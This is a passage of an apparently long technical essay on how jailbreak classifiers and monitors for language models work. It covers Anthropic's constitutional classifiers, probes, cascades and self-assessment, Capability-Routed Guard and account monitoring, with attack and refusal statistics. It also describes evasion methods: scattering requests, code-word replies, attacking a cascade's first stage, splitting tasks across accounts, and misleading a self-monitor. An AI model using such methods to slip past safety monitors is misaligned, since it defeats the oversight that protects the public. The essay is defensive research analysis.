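An updated version had far fewer false alarms. On 10,000 synthetic jailbreak prompts, it cut the jailbreak success rate from 86% to 4.4%. Refusals in ordinary traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 extra refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations, but the increase was not statistically significant. The classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

Anthropic then opened a guarded model to the public for a week in February 2025. According to its announcement of *Constitutional Classifiers*, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours trying to jailbreak it, in more than 300,000 chats. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days. Four participants did in the last two days, and Anthropic judged that one of them had a universal jailbreak and another had a borderline one.

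The attackers had two advantages that they would lack in practice. They learned from an automated grader whether an answer was detailed enough, while a real attacker would have to find out by following the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, so any weakness the attackers found kept working.

Even so, the classifiers can be beaten, as Davies and colleagues' automated search also showed. These results show that a classifier without reasons can keep skilled people searching for days for a way past it. They can't show whether written reasons would have made the classifiers harder or easier to evade, because none of the reasoning guards in the earlier comparisons faced a similar campaign.

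### Judging the reply together with the request

In January 2026 Anthropic described a successor in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, by Cunningham, Wei and colleagues. Further testing had revealed two weaknesses in the original. Attackers could get past the input classifier by scattering a harmful request across an innocent-looking text and having the model reassemble it. They could also get past the output classifier by having the model reply in code words, because that classifier checked the reply without the request that explained the code.

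In the book club example, a reader might ask the chatbot to call the murderer "the lighthouse" and then tell him which character the lighthouse is. Someone who reads only the reply would see a harmless sentence about a lighthouse.

These disguises also make the protected model less capable. Claude Opus 4 correctly answered 74% of a set of hard science questions in plain form, but only 49% under one attack of this type and 32% under another. Since the loss depends on the disguise, attackers may find others that weaken the model less.

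Anthropic's solution was an exchange classifier, which reads the request and then checks the request and reply together as the model writes the reply. The researchers gave the existing input classifier both sides of the conversation, with no special training. It cost about 50% more to run than the original pair of classifiers, because a larger model was reading the replies.

This change gives the classifier more evidence rather than more reasoning. A reasoning guard given only the sentence about the lighthouse could not work out what it meant.

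### A probe inside the protected model

To save money, the researchers turned to a linear probe that reads every layer of the protected model. They estimate such a probe on Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate 4-billion-parameter classifier would need about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

Training a probe to score a reply as it is being written is hard because each label applies to a whole exchange. Suppose the book club's chatbot writes two plot summaries that open with the same harmless paragraph, and only one goes on to name the murderer. Ordinary training would label the opening harmful in one case and harmless in the other, pushing the probe's score there towards 50%.

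The researchers avoided this by averaging the probe's logits over 16 tokens and then giving more weight to the positions where the average was high:

w_t = exp(z_t) ÷ Σ_s exp(z_s)

Here z_t is the averaged logit at position t, and w_t is that position's share of the training loss. If a harmful summary has averaged logits of −4 and −3 in its opening and 3 where it names the murderer, the weights are 0.1%, 0.2% and 99.7%. Training then hardly penalises the probe for classifying the opening as harmless. In a harmless summary, the same formula puts most of the penalty on any point where the probe came close to a false alarm.

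The comparison between the probe and separate classifiers used about 7,000 exchanges from human red-teamers whose work had not been used in training. Each classifier's threshold was set so that it refused 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real ChatGPT conversations.

Attacks succeeded about 1.4% of the time against the probe, making it almost as good as a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5 and better than one about a third of that size. But the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often, which matters for the people most likely to make them.

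Combining the probe with the Haiku classifier worked better than either alone, because they tended to make different mistakes. Combining two separate classifiers helped less, because their outputs were more alike. The researchers chose the weights for each combination on the same data they used to measure it, so the reported gains are slightly overstated, but equal weights did nearly as well.

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* also claims that probes are harder to fool, because manipulating a model's internal representations is much harder than manipulating its output. Lee and colleagues made a similar argument for LADE, but a targeted attack still got past it about half the time. So a probe probably makes evasion harder but doesn't rule it out.

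### The finished system

In the final design, the probe watches every exchange. If its score crosses a threshold, the system calls the Haiku classifier and combines the two logits:

z_final = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier

The system refuses if the combined score is high enough. Neither stage writes a rationale, and nothing in the formula depends on one.

The researchers had people attack four successive designs. They counted a high-risk vulnerability whenever a single attack got answers to more than five of eight target questions, each with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answer.

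| Design | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 attempts | Relative compute | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small exchange classifier, then a larger one | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 | 28 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

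The cost has fallen sharply. Anthropic reports that the final system adds roughly 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4.

The gain in robustness is less certain because the counts are so small. At the first design's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce about 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities, with a 12% chance of one or none. The campaigns also differed. For the last two designs, Anthropic raised the top reward to $35,000, replaced half of the questions and gave participants sample questions with their marking schemes. These changes should have helped the attackers, which makes it more likely that the improvement is real, but they also make the rates harder to compare.

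No participant in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak for the final system or the two-classifier cascade. But expert red-teamers outside the programme did find one for the cascade, with a lot of effort and automated tools. A bounty programme's failure to find a universal jailbreak is therefore weak evidence that none exists.

Anthropic says that refusals fell by 87%, from 0.38% in the 2025 paper to 0.05% with the final system. But in the table, the older design refused 0.073% of traffic, so the like-for-like improvement is about a third. The two intermediate designs refused slightly less than the final one.

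The low figure also comes from one deployment, on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* says Anthropic called Claude Fable 5's classifiers an extension of this earlier work. Anthropic set them much more strictly, however. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reported that when the model launched in June 2026, the question "What is protein?" triggered a switch to a weaker model. The question got a normal answer within days.

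### What a slower second stage can and can't recover

Anthropic's system is a cascade, and an operator could put a reasoning guard in the second stage. This would be practical because the probe sends only about 5.5% of traffic onwards. Even a guard as slow as GuardReasoner-8B, which takes 27 times as long per verdict as a single-pass guard, would need only about 1.5 times as long in total as a single-pass guard that checked everything.

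How much it would improve security depends on where the misses occur. Suppose classifier A misses 10% of harmful requests, and classifier B examines only what A flags and misses 5% of that. The cascade misses

10% + (90% × 5%) = 14.5%

The cascade misses more than either classifier does alone. Even if B were a perfect reasoning guard, the cascade would miss 10%, because those requests would never reach B.

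The alternative is to run both classifiers on everything and let either one block. A harmful request then gets through only when both miss it, which happens for 10% × 5% = 0.5% of harmful requests if their errors are independent. But every false alarm from either classifier becomes a refusal. The table assumes independent errors throughout.

| Invented figures | Harmful requests missed | Harmless requests refused |
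|---|---|---|
| A alone | 10% | 5% |
| B alone | 5% | 1% |
| Cascade, B checks what A flags | 14.5% | 0.05% |
| Cascade with a perfect B | 10% | 0% |
| Cascade, A's threshold lowered so that it misses 2% and flags 20% | 6.9% | 0.2% |
| A and B check everything, either can block | 0.5% | 6% |

In a cascade, the second stage removes false alarms, so the operator can set the first stage to flag far more than it could if every flag meant a refusal. Anthropic set the smaller classifier in its two-classifier cascade to flag the vast majority of known attacks, and about 10% of traffic went on to the larger one. A reasoning guard that was good at recognising harmless requests could therefore make a cascade more secure indirectly, by letting the operator lower the first stage's threshold.

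The 0.5% figure is optimistic because two classifiers often miss the same requests. If A also missed every request that B missed, letting either one block would give a miss rate of 5%, the same as B alone. This is why the low correlation between the probe and the Haiku classifier matters. For the same reason, a reasoning guard trained on the same examples as the fast classifier may add less than its own accuracy suggests.

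An adaptive attacker would target the first stage. Anyone who finds a wording that the probe scores as harmless has evaded the whole system, because the second stage never examines it.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* describes a different first stage at OpenAI, where a fast classifier only decides whether the content concerns a high-risk subject such as biology. If it does, the system runs a second check that uses more compute. Recognising a subject is easier than recognising a disguised attack, so this filter can probably miss less. But it also sends harmless biology content, such as students' homework, to the second check, and it gives no protection if the disguise hides the subject.

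### Asking the model to assess its own conversation

Anthropic has also begun to use the protected model as a monitor. Its self-assessment system, announced in October 2026, asks Claude to judge each conversation immediately after replying. According to BusinessToday's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity*, the assessment can include a reason, a category of harm, a priority and whether Claude refused. The system flags conversations for later review but doesn't block anything, and users don't see the assessment. It has been running since June on Fable 5 and the models released after it.

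On Fable 5, at a false-positive rate of 1%, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a more resource-intensive classifier had flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones. These figures measure agreement with the other classifier, so they don't account for harmful conversations that it missed. If it caught 90% of harmful conversations, we could be sure only that self-assessment caught 78% of those, or about 70% of all harmful conversations.

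A 1% false-positive rate is acceptable for a monitor but would be far too high for a filter. It would flag 10,000 of every million harmless conversations, and it is 20 times the share of traffic that the production classifiers refuse.

*অনৈতিক আচরণ শনাক্ত হলে গোপনে কথোপকথন পর্যালোচনা করবে ক্লড*, a report in the Bangladeshi newspaper Prothom Alo, adds that each check takes about 10 extra tokens and increases computing costs by less than 2%, because the model has already processed the conversation. In one test, Anthropic left examples of fraud and cyberattacks out of the training data, and self-assessment still detected 90% of them.

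Whether the model writes its reason before or after its verdict matters for evasion. Neither newspaper gives the order, but ten tokens is barely enough for a short sentence, let alone for working through a disguised request. Prothom Alo also reports that when Claude finds no sign of risk, it marks the conversation as normal and moves on. The verdict therefore probably comes first, with an explanation only when Claude finds a sign of risk. If so, self-assessment is a single-pass classifier that explains its verdict afterward.

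The system has one advantage over an ordinary single-pass guard because Claude must decipher an encoded request to answer it, and so may not need to decode the text again to assess the conversation. The detector in *TrajGuard* shares this advantage. But a prompt that misled Claude while it was answering could mislead it again during that assessment. BusinessToday reports that Anthropic expects the system to miss some deliberate attempts at evasion.

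### Limiting how much the protected model reasons

*Capability-Routed Guard* (Liu, Wu and Sakuma, August 2026) describes a system that uses written analysis before the verdict and also controls how much reasoning the protected model may do. The system is designed for models that an operator can reach only through a company's interface, without access to weights or hidden reasoning.

A smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, first reads the request and writes down several things separately: what the user is really asking for, what evidence bears on safety, how much harmful ability an answer would give, and a short rationale. A second step turns these notes into a risk score r from 0 to 5, which normally decides what happens next:

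- If r is at or above a high threshold, the system blocks the request.
- If r is between the two thresholds, the protected model gets a cleaned-up version of the request and a small reasoning budget, such as 1,024 tokens on Gemini.
- If r is below the lower threshold, the protected model gets the cleaned-up request and its normal reasoning budget.

A further check then compares the answer with the task that the smaller model wrote down at the start.

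Cascades have the guard examine suspicious requests more closely. Capability-Routed Guard instead reduces how much the protected model reasons about them, on the theory that some jailbreaks need a long chain of thought to work. This is plausible, since Zaremba and colleagues found that a few attacks succeeded more often with a little extra reasoning.

Liu and colleagues tested it with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the protected model, using harmful requests disguised by five methods aimed at reasoning models. The average column is calculated from the five published rates. The last column includes all refusals of harmless but alarming-sounding requests, including Gemini's own.

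| Defence | Average attack success | Worst case | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86% | 100% | 11.4% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 62% | 100% | 14.0% |
| IntentionReasoner, which reasons about intent and rewrites risky requests | 44% | 94% | 14.2% |
| Capability-Routed Guard | 4% | 12% | 12.0% |

IntentionReasoner beat Llama Guard 3 at nearly the same refusal rate. This slightly favours reasoning, although the two systems differ in many other ways. Capability-Routed Guard beat both by a wide margin, but when protecting OpenAI's o4-mini, it raised refusals of harmless requests from 4.8% to 8.8%.

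The researchers removed parts of the system to see what each did. Without the final check on the answer, the strongest attack's success rate rose from 12% to 26%. When they replaced the structured notes with a plain filter, refusals of harmless requests rose from 12.0% to 28.4%. The notes therefore helped the system tell harmless requests from harmful ones, which is the job a reasoning guard would have in the second stage of a cascade.

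Liu and colleagues also adapted the strongest attack using full knowledge of the guard's instructions. More requests got past the opening stage, but the final check caught them, and the attack's overall success rate stayed the same. This result is encouraging, but it covers only one adapted attack, and they don't claim that the system would withstand others.

### Watching accounts over many requests

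All of these systems evaluate one exchange at a time. An operator can also combine evidence from everything an account sends, so a guard that is easy to evade once may be much harder to attack repeatedly without being noticed.

In this version of the five-flag rule, five flags lead to a review of the account instead of a ban. The table compares honest users who send 1,000 requests with an attacker who sends 20. The guard in this example is weak and misses half of the attacker's attempts.

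| Invented figures | Requests | Chance of a flag on each | Expected flags | Chance of five or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest user, false-positive rate 0.05% | 1,000 | 0.05% | 0.5 | 0.02% |
| Honest user, false-positive rate 1% | 1,000 | 1% | 10 | 97% |
| Attacker | 20 | 50% | 10 | 99% |

At a false-positive rate of 0.05%, the five-flag rule catches the attacker and almost never an honest user. At 1%, both have the same expected number of flags, so the count alone can't distinguish them. The operator can still tell them apart by the share of their requests that the guard flags, which is 1% for the honest user and 50% for the attacker. Anthropic used a similar rule to analyse its bounty programme, counting a participant's queries as red-teaming only if the classifiers had refused more than 5% of them.

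Neither rule depends on how the guard reached its verdicts, so account monitoring protects both reasoning guards and single-pass classifiers. It also lets the operator learn from an attack. Anthropic's write-up of its public demo suggests examining users who repeatedly trigger the classifiers, and updating the classifiers if one of them has found a weakness.

Monitoring of this kind can be slower and more expensive than a filter because nobody is waiting for the result. Anthropic's safeguards report of May 2025 listed offline monitoring as a separate layer from its real-time classifiers. Self-assessment now supplies flags for offline monitoring too. According to Prothom Alo, in August 2026 self-assessment identified more than 100,000 incidents involving child sexual abuse that were linked to a single customer, and Anthropic reported them to the authorities.

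The calculation above treats false alarms as independent, but they cluster. A biology teacher whose questions resemble forbidden ones will trigger the guard repeatedly, and a count of flags can make her look like an attacker. As with appeals, written reasons would help a reviewer decide whether to restrict the account.

Attackers can also spread their attempts over many accounts, or split a harmful task into questions that each look innocent. Counting flags doesn't catch split tasks, because the questions raise no flags. To catch them, the operator has to examine a user's unflagged requests together. A slow guard that can reason about how the requests fit together is better suited to this than a fast one that scores each request alone.
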